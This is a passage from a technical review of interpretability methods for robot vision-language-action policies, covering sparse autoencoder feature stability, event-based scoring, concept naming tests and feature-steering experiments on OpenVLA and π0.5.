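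Language-model results suggest that many features may not reappear when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is retrained with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs were more sensitive to the seed than those trained with a sparsity penalty. The SAEs used on robot policies have far fewer features, so the 30% figure may not apply to them.

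Measuring this for a whole dictionary is straightforward. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), following Paulo and Belrose, compares every direction in one SAE with every direction in another:

$$S_{ij} = \lvert \cos(d_i^{A}, d_j^{B}) \rvert$$

It then reports the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match above 0.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two different features can also have the same trace in an episode where their events coincide, and comparing directions avoids this problem.

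The event-grounded study reports that its SAEs' reconstruction quality and the policy's success rate with reconstructed activations are stable across seeds. The individual features may still differ between seeds, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

Even if all seeds produced the same feature, its name would still be uncertain. Every seed uses the same policy and episodes, so a feature that responds to a low arm would recur as reliably as one that responds to a grasp. Features that follow slow trends would recur too.

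The second reason is that the SigLIP image encoder's heatmap is denser and lacks event-related bursts. This comparison also rests on one episode, in which the robot puts orange juice in a basket, and on the top 15 features. A dense heatmap is weak evidence that a model lacks robot training, because Swann and colleagues also describe π0.5's heatmaps as denser on DROID than on LIBERO, which they attribute to DROID's more varied scenes.

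The same figure also shows π0.5's own embedding layer, which supplies the input to the backbone. Its heatmap differs from SigLIP's, so training changed something by that stage, but it looks more like layer 0 than the later layers with clear bursts. Counting the features that respond to grasps in each layer, across many episodes, would be a better way to find where the bursts arise than comparing two pictures.

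### How far readers agree

People can see patterns that aren't there. The BERT study measured this by mixing in sets of ten randomly chosen sentences without telling the annotators which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and they disagreed about another 38%. They disagreed about only 8% of the sets made up of neurons' top sentences. Annotators' habits also differed, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another reporting 1.6.

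Swann and colleagues report no comparable measurement for heatmaps. They don't say how often two people independently reached the same judgement about a feature, or how many random traces would have passed as interpretable.

The agreement rate between two readers would need a correction for chance. If each reader called 79% of features interpretable at random, matching the share in Swann and colleagues' sample, they would agree on about 67% of them. An observed agreement of 80% would then give a corrected score, known as Cohen's kappa, of about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreeing that a feature is interpretable is also easier than agreeing on its name, so the readers should write down names separately.

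A researcher could measure how often readers see false matches by mixing real pairs with decoys, which show the camera frames of one episode above the heatmap of another episode of the same task. If readers named grasp features almost as often in the decoys as in the real pairs, their names would reflect the usual timing of the task more than anything specific to the episode.

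## Scoring features against events and held-out labels

Researchers can reduce the reader's influence on the result by defining events before they look at any feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* finds events in the gripper's motion and ranks features by how sharply their activations change around those events. Ahmed and colleagues label every frame using a fixed list of concepts and keep a feature's name only if that name passes a numerical test on held-out episodes.

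### Finding events in the gripper's path

The event-grounded method reduces each rollout to a few keyframes using Automatic Waypoint Extraction, which looks for the smallest set of points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the true path at every timestep. The event-grounded study uses a distance of 0.05, which is 5 cm if positions are in metres. When a robot lowers its gripper to a bowl, lifts the bowl, carries it sideways and lowers it onto a plate, the path has corners at the bowl, at the top of the lift and above the plate, and these corners become keyframes. Rollouts average four to five keyframes in three of LIBERO's four suites, and six to seven in LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer.

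The next step groups each task's keyframes into event types. Each keyframe's description combines an image embedding of the five frames around it (weight 1.0), the gripper's position and open-or-close command (0.5), and the fraction of the rollout completed (0.4). A clustering algorithm groups keyframes with similar descriptions, and the researchers keep a cluster only if it appears in at least half of the task's rollouts. This leaves 35 to 61 event types per suite of ten tasks, or about four to six per task. The researchers partly determined this number by tuning the weights to give each task about as many clusters as a rollout has keyframes.

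For OpenVLA, a vision-language model then looks at examples from each cluster and writes a short phrase and a phase label, such as "pre-grasp" or "detach". The labels help people read the results, but the scores don't depend on them, so a wrong label can't change the ranking.

Because the keyframes come only from the gripper's position, the method misses any event that leaves the gripper's path unchanged. For example, if an object slips from the fingers while the arm stays on course, the path has no corner, so the method creates no keyframe. It also misses the wrist turning in place or a new object coming into view during a straight reach. The researchers suggest also using object motion, contact and force to detect events.

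### Matching a trace to three shapes

Around each keyframe, the method takes a window of 11 timesteps, from five before to five after. It compares the feature's trace in that window with three templates. The pulse template peaks at the keyframe and falls away evenly on both sides. At a distance of $\delta$ timesteps from the keyframe, its value is

$$q_{\text{pulse}}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{|\delta|}{6}$$

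The step-up template is −1 before the keyframe and +1 from the keyframe onward, and the step-down template has the opposite signs. The pulse fits a brief burst, while the steps fit a feature that switches on or off and stays that way. The method subtracts each template's mean and scales the template to length one, giving $\tilde{q}$. It then multiplies the template by the trace at each timestep, adds up the products and applies ReLU, so that a negative total becomes zero:

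$$\text{score} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde{q}(\delta)\, z_{t+\delta}\Bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the keyframe's timestep, and each $z$ is the feature's strength at one timestep, averaged over that timestep's vectors.

Suppose a feature has strengths 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 in the window. After scaling, the pulse template has weights of 0.51 at the keyframe, 0.33 one step away and 0.14 two steps away, with negative weights further out. The pulse score is

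$$0.4(0.51) + 2(0.3)(0.33) + 2(0.1)(0.14) \approx 0.43$$

The step-up template has a weight of −0.33 at each of the five timesteps before the keyframe and 0.28 at each of the six from the keyframe onward. The strengths add up to 0.4 over the first five timesteps and 0.8 over the last six, so the step-up score is $0.8(0.28) - 0.4(0.33) \approx 0.09$. The step-down score would be −0.09, which ReLU sets to zero.

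The table compares this burst with three other invented traces:

| Trace in the window | Pulse | Step up | Step down | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst centred on the keyframe | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.11 |
| The same burst two steps later | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Off, then steady at 0.4 from the keyframe onward | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Steady at 0.9 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

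The steady feature has by far the highest average but scores zero because it doesn't change at the event. The late burst fits the step-up template better than the pulse template, so the best-fitting template doesn't reliably describe the trace's shape. This matters because the fingers may not close exactly at a corner in the path.

If one rollout contains several keyframes of the same event type, the method averages their scores for each template before it picks the best one. For example, if a rollout contains both the centred and the late burst, the averages are 0.30 for the pulse and 0.21 for the step up, so the feature scores 0.30. The method then averages over rollouts, and then over all event types in the suite.

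Some well-timed features still score poorly. The score is proportional to strength, so a feature that peaks at 0.04 gets a tenth of the score of one with the same timing that peaks at 0.4. There is also no template for a dip, so a feature that stays at 0.4 but drops briefly to zero at the keyframe, the inverse of the centred burst, scores only 0.09.

The method also doesn't account for what a feature does between events, so a feature that bursts at every grasp and at 20 other moments can score as well as one that bursts only at grasps. Even noise scores above zero, because ReLU removes the negative values that would otherwise cancel the positive ones. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, each template's average score is about $0.4\sigma$. Scoring the same features in randomly placed windows would show how much of a score comes from such fluctuations.

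### What the event ranking selects

The event-grounded study compares this ranking with one based on average strength over the whole task. The 5% overlap on OpenVLA is one feature out of 20 if the top five from each suite are counted together. On π0.5, the two rankings share 48% of their top features, with slightly more overlap in the backbone (52%) than in the action expert (44%). The overlap may be higher on π0.5 because its strong features also fluctuate more, and the event score grows with the size of a change.

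A third ranking uses average strength inside the event windows. It shares 95% of its top features with the whole-task ranking on OpenVLA and 97% on π0.5, so choosing features that are strong near events is almost the same as choosing features that are strong over the whole task. The event ranking differs from both because it measures changes in strength.

The average over all event types favours features that respond to many kinds of event. If a suite has 36 event types and a grasp feature scores 0.43 on four of them and zero on the rest, its final score is 0.05, half that of a feature that scores 0.10 on every event. The study's heatmaps of event scores show that a few features score high across many events in OpenVLA and in the π0.5 backbone. In the action expert, the high scores are spread over many features, and they vary most between events at layer 17. Ranking features within the grasp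 clusters is therefore a better way to find a grasp feature than ranking them across the suite.

The ranking is stable for a fixed SAE. When the researchers resampled the rollouts 1,000 times, the new top five on OpenVLA usually contained all of the original five, and the new top three in the action expert usually contained two of the original three. Retraining the SAE from another random seed changes the top features much more. After the researchers matched features by direction, only zero to two of the top five recurred, although the overall rankings still correlated at about 0.9. They note that one SAE may represent a direction as a single feature while another splits it into several correlated ones. A feature's rank therefore describes its place in one dictionary, and a different dictionary may contain no exact counterpart.

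### Naming features by precision and recall

A high event score doesn't establish what a feature represents. Ahmed and colleagues address this by fixing a list of concepts before they examine any activations. The list includes state concepts, which describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts, which describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next" or "arm moving down next".

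The simulator supplies labels for every simulated frame. On a real robot, the labels come from the arm's kinematics, the hand's joint sensors and object masks that other models produce from the camera images. If a measurement error could flip a label, the researchers leave it unknown. A human check of 30 demonstrations found no wrong labels.

A feature fires when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the highest value it reached while the SAE was being fitted. The researchers try fractions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because weak activations often occur in more varied situations than strong ones. Let $F$ be the set of activation vectors on which the feature fires and $X$ the set on which the concept is true. The rule uses

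$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|X|}$$

Precision is the share of a feature's firings at which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires. A feature is named after a concept only if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and there are at least 50 firings. If several combinations of concept and firing level qualify, the name comes from the one with the highest recall.

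As an invented example, suppose "gripper closing next" is true on 1,000 of the frames used for naming, with one vector per frame. One feature gives these counts:

| Firing level | Firings | Firings with the gripper closing next | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 210 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 141 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

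The two higher levels qualify, and the rule selects 0.2 because recall is higher there. Suppose that "arm low" is true on 4,000 frames, including 147 of the same 150 firings. Its precision is 0.98, but its recall is 147/4,000, or 0.04, so it fails at that level. When two concepts are true at nearly all of a feature's firings, the rule selects the rarer one, which usually makes the name more specific.

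The held-out test keeps the concept and firing level fixed. The name must meet the same thresholds, with firings in at least five episodes and no more than half of them in any one episode. If the feature fires 90 times on held-out frames and the gripper closes next after 83 of those firings, its precision is 0.92. The name would still fail if 50 of the 90 firings came from one episode.

The test on held-out episodes matters most because it is more demanding. For OpenVLA and π0.5, the researchers fitted the SAE on even-numbered frames and chose feature names on odd-numbered frames of the same episodes, so each naming frame is almost a copy of one used in fitting. The held-out episodes for OpenVLA include new starting positions and a task that was not used to fit the SAE or name features. For π0.5 in simulation, the held-out episodes have objects shifted by up to 12 or 13 cm and rotated by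 up to 45 degrees.

When a heatmap row named "gripper closing next" rises above its firing level, the gripper is nearly always about to close, but because the recall threshold is low, the row may stay dark at most closings. Recall also counts frames instead of events, so a feature that fires for one frame at the start of every 20-frame grasp has a recall of only 0.05, even though it marks every grasp. Drawing the firing level on the heatmap would help, since activations below it have no tested meaning.

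### Results against controls

A feature's name could have high precision by chance if the concept is true almost all the time. If the gripper is open on 92% of frames, a feature that fires at random will have a precision of about 0.92 for "gripper open". Ahmed and colleagues check for this by shuffling the labels, which keeps each concept's frequency but breaks its link to the activations. No names survived the shuffling on OpenVLA, the real robot or LingBot-VLA, a policy tested on simulated two-armed tasks.

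They also apply the rule to the layer's raw coordinates and to random directions. For π0.5, they used one task from each LIBERO suite and counted the distinct concepts whose names held on new object layouts:

| Source of names | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 |
| Raw coordinates | 16 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Random directions | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
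| Concepts named by learned features alone | 36 | 32 | 28 | 37 |

These totals combine three layers from both the backbone and the action expert. The learned features matched about three to four times as many concepts as the raw coordinates did, but they also had more chances to match, because each dictionary has four times as many features as its layer has coordinates.

The advantage of SAE features over raw coordinates depends on the kind of concept. On LingBot-VLA's pot-lifting task, features from two SAEs with different random starts matched 9 and 10 state concepts, compared with 4 for raw coordinates. The gap was smaller for decisions, with 28 and 29 matched by the SAE features and 25 by raw coordinates, because the action expert produces actions and many of its directions already follow them. On a bell-pressing task, features from one SAE matched 11 decisions, no more than raw coordinates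 did, while features from the other matched 19.

For OpenVLA, the researchers fitted another SAE to a copy of the policy with untrained weights, and it yielded no named concepts. This is encouraging, given that Heap and colleagues found readable SAE features in untrained language models. However, 84% of the features in this SAE never activated, so the control had far fewer usable features than the trained version. On the real robot, a linear probe could still find the concepts in an untrained π0.5 backbone, with a median AUROC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.998 for the trained backbone. Untrained weights therefore pass on much of the information in the images and joint readings.

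Neurons identified no concepts in OpenVLA but did better in π0.5. In the π0.5 action expert, they identified 6 to 8 concepts per task, compared with 7 to 10 for the SAE at the same layers. But all except one of the neurons' concepts were true at every action token. The neurons identified only one decision about a single step of the action chunk, compared with six for the SAE.

Feature names should also stay the same when the SAE is retrained. For OpenVLA, SAEs from two random starts shared 81–83% of their named features, and 73% of the shared features had the same name, so about 60% of named features reappeared with the same name. This is much better than the zero to two of five features that recurred in the event ranking, but the results aren't directly comparable because features are easier to match across the full named set than within a list of five, and the studies use different kinds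 of SAE. Ahmed and colleagues use a sparsity penalty, while the event-grounded study uses a version of TopK, the type that Paulo and Belrose found more sensitive to the seed.

Because this method encodes each token separately, it can also test whether a feature responds in the right part of the image, which a pooled trace cannot do. In π0.5, features named for the basket detected patches showing the basket with a precision of 0.92 on new layouts, compared with 0.09 for guessing from the patch's position alone. For the robot arm, the figures were 0.92 and 0.04.

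On the physical robot, π0.5 controlled an arm with a six-joint hand in two tasks. One was to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and the other was to stack two cups inside a third. At the last token of the instruction in the backbone, 24 features kept names for 11 state concepts in the stove task, and another four kept names for closing the hand, opening it and moving down. In the cup task, 11 features covered five state concepts and one covered closing the hand. Raw coordinates, random directions and shuffled labels produced no names for these concepts. The rule requires a feature to fire in at least five episodes. Only five attempts per task were held out, so each of these features had to fire in all five.

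The results were weaker in the robot's action expert. For concepts that hold at every action token, such as an open hand, 3,231 random directions received names, covering 21 concepts, while 61 SAE features received names, covering 22. This is probably because one direction accounts for 34% of the variation in these activations and almost perfectly reveals the hand command, so a random direction that overlaps with it can receive a name too. We can learn little about the SAE from a name for one of these concepts, so the researchers count these names separately.

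A feature name that passes the rule can still be less reliable when researchers use it to track a concept through a whole attempt. Ahmed and colleagues report that tracking concepts this way gave a median precision per concept of 0.88–1.00 for OpenVLA, but only 0.62–0.85 for π0.5 at layer 11. Several features often share one name, and if any of them can mark the concept as present, their false positives add up. A heatmap row that merges all the "grasp" features would therefore need its own precision test.

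### Comparing tasks, or choosing the quantity first

Other researchers match features to concepts without using moments. Action Atlas, a public website by Grant and colleagues, lets users search SAE features by meaning and filter rollout videos by policy, benchmark, experiment and outcome. It also shows ordinary rollouts beside ones in which the researchers switched features off. The site covers more than 520 SAEs from five VLAs, and 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space.

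To link features to a concept, Grant and colleagues compare episodes of tasks that involve the concept with episodes of tasks that don't:

$$\text{score}_f = d_f \times \text{freq}_f$$

Here $d_f$ is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by their standard deviation. The second factor, $\text{freq}_f$, is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 most active. If a feature averages 0.30 in "open" tasks and 0.10 in others, with a standard deviation of 0.20, then $d_f = 1$. If it is among the top 64 in 40% of samples, its score is 0.4. A feature with $d_f = 3$ that is among the top 64 in only 5% of samples scores 0.15.

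Before the comparison, the researchers reduce each feature's activations to one maximum per episode, so the score doesn't reflect when the feature was active. A feature that responds to the drawer cabinet throughout an episode could score as highly for "open" as one that activates when the drawer moves. The event and naming methods could distinguish these two features. Grant and colleagues report that some of the features they identified encode general movements with no clear meaning.

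The videos partly make up for this, because a user can see what the robot does differently without the feature. But a trace under the frames would also show when the feature was active, which a concept score and a changed video don't.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the naming problem by choosing the quantity before they look for a direction. For them, a "feature" is a measurable property of the robot's behavior, such as the gripper's height, and not an entry in an SAE's dictionary. They train a linear probe, which they call an observer, on the mean-pooled activation vector $x_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

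$$\hat{\xi} = W_\ell^\top x_\ell + b_\ell$$

The probe's output $\hat{\xi}$ estimates the chosen quantity, and comparing it with the recorded value gives the error. The test covered OpenVLA, π0.5 and two related policies, using a held-out tenth of the data and the best layer for each quantity. The probes recovered the gripper's position with an $R^2$ of 0.81–1.00 and its orientation with an $R^2$ of 0.53–0.99. Upcoming actions were harder to predict, and their scores were about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO. OpenVLA received one image and no joint readings, so its probes could not simply copy the position from the input. The test would be easier if the split put timesteps from the same episode in both the training and held-out sets, because neighbouring timesteps are nearly identical.

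These results also show that mean-pooling keeps a good deal of information about the robot's state. A heatmap row could show a probe's estimate in real units, such as height in centimetres, whereas an SAE feature has no such units. But every probe needs labelled data, as Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a fixed list can't discover

Scoring a feature against a list of gripper states, task phases and known objects can only give it a name from that list. Suppose a feature responds whenever the arm stops moving. If the list includes "gripper closing next" but not "arm stationary", the feature may get the wrong name. Held-out episodes won't reveal the mistake if the arm stops at grasps in those episodes too. The scores for the two names can be compared only if someone thinks to add "arm stationary" to the list.

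A policy can represent a concept even when no SAE feature is named for it. On the real robot, linear probes detected every concept on the list in both parts of π0.5, with median AUROCs above 0.99, but only some of those concepts had a named SAE feature. The policy may spread a concept over several features, none of which passes alone. A feature can also go unnamed because it fires fewer than 50 times or because its concept isn't listed.

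Browsing heatmaps is still useful for finding concepts to add to the list. Swann and colleagues found the DROID lid feature, F1381, without setting out to look for lids. The template method would probably have missed it, because the feature's trace is usually one long bar with no change at a keyframe.

F1381's score also depends on the choice of label. If the label is the word "lid" in the instruction and each episode is one observation, the feature's recall is 116/135 (86%), but its precision is only 116/452 (26%), so the name "lid" would fail. A label based on the images could raise the precision above 90% if nearly all the episodes that activate the feature show a lid. An object detector like the one Ahmed and colleagues use on their robot could supply that label for every frame, and researchers could then test the name on new episodes.

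## Changing a feature to test whether the policy uses it

Even a name that holds on new episodes describes only when a feature is active, not whether the policy uses it. For example, the policy discards the output of layer 17 of the π0.5 backbone, so when Swann and colleagues pushed the activations there along directions from their dictionary, the gripper's path did not change at all.

Researchers test whether a policy uses a feature by steering, which means changing the feature while the policy runs. They compare the robot's behavior with and without the change, usually in closed-loop rollouts.

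### Adding, scaling and clamping

The simplest edit adds the feature's direction $v_i$ to the activation vector $x$:

$$x' = x + \beta v_i$$

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the push. Swann and colleagues add the same push at every token position during all ten denoising steps.

Another option is to scale the feature's current strength $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i v_i$$

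Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature (zeroing), setting it to 1 changes nothing, and values above 1 amplify the feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses this form because it keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A clamp sets the feature's strength to a fixed value $m$, which adds $(m - z_i)v_i$ if the rest of the vector stays the same.

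In the earlier example with $x = (0.1,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$, feature 3 had strength 2 and direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. Zeroing the feature changes $x$ to $(0.1,\ 0,\ 0)$. The 0.1 remains, even though the SAE's reconstruction left it out. Scaling the feature by 1.5 gives $(0.1,\ 1.8,\ 2.4)$, and clamping it at 4 gives $(0.1,\ 2.4,\ 3.2)$.

Grant and colleagues point out that scaling an inactive feature has no effect, because any multiple of zero is zero. Zeroing a feature therefore has an effect only where its heatmap row is coloured, and it tests whether the policy needs the feature at those moments. Adding the feature's direction also has an effect where the row is dark, so it tests whether the feature can produce a behavior that would not otherwise occur.

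The size of an added push, $\beta$, is hard to compare with a heatmap because $\beta$ is in the network's own units, while Swann and colleagues' heatmap strengths are fractions of the length of the centred activation vector. They used $\beta = 300$ to compare layers, which would match a burst of 0.4 only if the vector were 750 units long. With a shorter vector, the push would be stronger than the burst.

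### Hovering over the object and skipping the grasp

Swann and colleagues steered two of their general LIBERO features from the tenth timestep to the end of the episode. One of these, F128, is normally active when the gripper is above an object before a grasp. They strengthened it in three tasks: moving a bowl from a drawer to a plate, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting a can of soup in a basket. Each time, the robot approached the right object but hovered above it instead of picking it up.

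When steering kept the feature on, the robot stayed in the position the feature marks. This fits the feature's trace, which normally falls as the gripper closes.

F1902's activation normally rises as the robot carries an object to its goal. When Swann and colleagues strengthened the feature in the bowl and soup tasks and one with a white mug, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal. In the soup task, it ran into the basket and pushed it aside. The feature may signal to the rest of the network that the goal is close, as its trace suggests, but the robot might also behave this way if the network represented the object as already in hand.

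It is also unclear whether "the goal" means the basket or the basket's usual location. Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature can't separate an object from its usual location, because the two coincide in training. They tested this on a physical arm by replaying activations recorded during one task while the robot faced another. After they moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. Moving the basket before steering F1902 would show which of the two the arm goes to.

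The F128 and F1902 tests also need a comparison with other features. Swann and colleagues observe that π0.5 continues to approach and grasp relevant objects even under strong steering. Some apparently feature-specific effects could therefore be the policy's ordinary response to any disturbance. If steering ten other features from the same layer equally strongly never made the robot hover, the evidence that hovering is specific to F128 would be much stronger.

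Swann and colleagues write that many features with clean traces have a weak or unpredictable effect when steered, so they don't present these two as typical. They suggest that later layers may transform the change in complicated ways, or that the feature may predict an event without helping to cause it. Steering memorized features sometimes drove the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to replay a memorized behavior.

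They tested F128 and F1902 only in simulation. Grant and colleagues cite a later version of the work in which changing SAE features altered which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction.

### Removing one feature at a time

The event-grounded study measured how often the robot still succeeded after losing a single feature for the whole rollout. It tested the top five features from each ranking on OpenVLA and the top three on π0.5, removing each one separately. The table gives the average success rates in percent:

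| Part of the policy | No edit | Change most at events | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layers 0–16 | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.7–96.7 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
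| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

On OpenVLA, removing a feature that changes at events cut success by 19.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 points for the features most active near events. Removing random features caused no drop. The size of the edit probably doesn't explain the difference, since removing a highly active feature should change the activation more. Nearly all of the drop came from the top three features.

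The random features are a weaker control than they seem. In OpenVLA's layer 31, about 2,600 features are ever active, with 64 on at a time, so an average one is on for about 2% of the vectors and removing it usually changes nothing. In layer 5 of the action expert, about 150 features are ever active, and an average one is on 42% of the time. Removing random features also did the most damage there, cutting success by 23.4 points. A fairer control would use random features that are active as often and as strongly as the selected ones.

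### When the robot behaves as before

Removing any single feature had little effect on the π0.5 backbone, possibly because several features carry the same information and the others make up for the missing one. The event-grounded study tested this by removing 16 random active features together. At layer 0, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. At layer 5, success fell by 9 to 19 points depending on the suite, and at layer 16 it hardly changed.

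Grant and colleagues also attribute their null results to redundancy. When they removed single features linked to a concept, nothing changed in 28% of the concept and task combinations for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. But some of these features may have been mislabeled. Removing all the features linked to a concept together would help separate the two explanations, because if the robot still behaved normally, redundancy among those features could not be the reason.

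The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. The π0.5 action expert reads from the backbone at each layer, so a change late in the backbone reaches fewer of the expert's layers. This explains why removing 16 features did less harm in deeper layers. Swann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pushed ten random features per layer in five episodes each. The gripper moved furthest when they edited the first layer of the action expert. The effect shrank sharply in later expert layers and was consistently smaller in the backbone. They used the same $\beta$ everywhere, so differences in the length of the activation vectors could explain part of this pattern.

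An edit can also be too weak to show whether the policy uses a feature. In a separate test on OpenVLA, the event-grounded study scaled the selected feature to 0.6 of its strength instead of removing it, and success stayed at about 72%. Testing several strengths is therefore more informative than testing one.

Removing a feature can change a policy's behavior without changing its success rate. On OpenVLA, the study compared rollouts from the same starting state with and without a feature. Even when both succeeded, removing an event-aligned feature shifted the gripper's path by 4.5 cm on average, compared with 1.8 cm for a random feature. An unchanged success rate is therefore much stronger evidence that the policy doesn't use a feature if the gripper's path is also unchanged.

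### When the policy breaks down

In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the policy fail, whichever ranking had selected it. In one task that normally takes 97 steps, removing feature 980 at layer 17 made the arm unstable until the episode timed out at 220 steps. The event-grounded study interprets this as general sensitivity, not as evidence that each feature has a role in a particular event. Grant and colleagues found the same fragility in π0.5's action expert and GR00T's action layers, where at least 40% of their removals at most depths cut success by 50 percentage points or more. In the other three policies, the share was below 10% at almost every layer.

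One way to test for general disruption is to push the activation equally far in a direction that has nothing to do with the SAE. The event-grounded study did this at layer 17 of the action expert, using 20 tasks and a selected feature scaled to 0.6:

| Edit of equal size | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| Selected SAE feature | 77.0% |
| Principal component | 79.5% |
| Single coordinate | 83.0% |
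| Independent component | 84.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |
| Average difference between event and non-event moments | 90.5% |

Every edit did some harm, and editing the SAE feature did only slightly more than editing a principal component. Most of the 22-point drop therefore can't be attributed to anything specific to the SAE feature. The random direction is a slightly stronger baseline than an arbitrary one, because it was chosen from 64 candidates using the same event ranking.

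Another check is whether the damage is specific to the task. The event-grounded study took the highest-scoring feature for each of 30 events and suppressed it in the event's own task and in a different one. On OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In the action expert, where the features kept 0.7 of their strength, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features evidently matter for manipulation in general. They could be features for reaching or gripping, or they could merely keep the activations in a range that the policy can handle.

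How long a feature is removed also matters, because removing it for a whole episode can push the robot into situations it doesn't normally encounter. The study selected 180 starting states, across 12 tasks, from which π0.5 normally succeeds. Removing one layer 17 feature throughout the episode reduced success to 16.7%. Removing it only for the 30 steps before the task would normally end left success at 71.1%, and removing it only for the last ten of those steps left success at 83.9%. Removing a random feature for the same 30 steps left success at 91.7%.

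If the heatmap shows a feature bursting at the grasp, a researcher can remove the feature only during the burst and check whether the grasp fails while the approach stays normal. Removing another, equally strong feature during the same steps would show whether any disturbance at that moment has the same effect.

The collapse is reproducible, though not necessarily specific. With new starting states and three separately trained SAEs, removing top features from layer 17 cut success by 67 to 89 points.

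The robot's behaviour after an edit is often more informative than its failure rate. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations in two late layers of the action expert with activations recorded during another task, and the robot's actions followed the recorded task in 99.6% of episodes. When they tried random directions of the same length, success on the assigned task fell from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to zero on LIBERO-Object, but the robot's actions resembled the recorded task no more often than chance.

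### Raising the bowl higher

The event-grounded study also looked for edits that change how the robot performs a task without making it fail. It amplified features in layer 5 of π0.5's action expert and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. Amplifying feature 846, which the ranking had selected, to 1.5 times its normal strength raised the lift by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. In a different bowl task, amplifying a randomly chosen feature, 948, raised the lift by 6.1 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials.

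These results show that a feature can change a movement without having a high event score. Because the two tasks differ, we can't tell from these numbers which feature is better at raising the bowl. Each feature was also the most striking of the six tested in its task, so these gains overstate what a typical feature would produce.

A follow-up on 30 unused starting states gave smaller effects. Amplifying feature 21 by a factor of 1.5 raised the bowl 0.9 cm higher than no edit and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature by the same factor. Doubling its strength raised the bowl less, by only 0.6 cm. Feature 628 raised a milk carton higher than no edit did but no higher than a random feature did, so a comparison with no edit alone would have made the edit look successful.

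The researchers then gave the robot an unrelated instruction to see whether feature 21 could produce the lift by itself. The unedited policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, and amplifying the feature lowered the average lift by 4.1 cm. The feature could adjust a lift the policy was already making but couldn't start one.

The study also scaled π0.5's action-expert features in a task where the policy had to move a real arm toward red or yellow chips. Stronger suppression at layer 17 left the gripper farther from the chips named in the instruction. Results at earlier layers were noisier. The researchers kept the changes small because a badly chosen strength could cause large, dangerous movements.

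### Clamping a named motion

A stronger test is to predict which direction the robot will move. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features named for upcoming motions, such as "move up", at 1.5 times the highest strength recorded while fitting the SAE. They ran OpenVLA on tasks they had not used to fit the SAE or name the features, from six to eight starting positions per suite, and counted the steps on which the commanded motion matched the feature's name.

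The 14 tests cover seven different motions, since the researchers repeated some of them across suites. In 12 of the tests, clamping the feature raised the share of matching steps from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. In 11 of those 12, within 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 cm along the named axis from where it was in the unclamped run. The other was a rotation, which has no such distance.

The controls make this result much more specific evidence of a feature's effect than a fall in success. For those 12 concepts, clamping other active features to the same multiple, or adding a random direction of equal size, never raised the share by more than 0.08. With a direction fitted to the motion labels by regression, the share reached 0.95 to 1.00. A single SAE feature therefore steered about as well as the direction that used labels.

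Both exceptions involved features named "move down". Clamping one feature raised the share from 0.34 to 0.68 in one suite and from 0.35 to 0.54 in another. Pushing along the combined direction of all the features with that name raised it to 1.00 in both. This decision is apparently spread over several of the policy's features, so testing only one would have underestimated their role.

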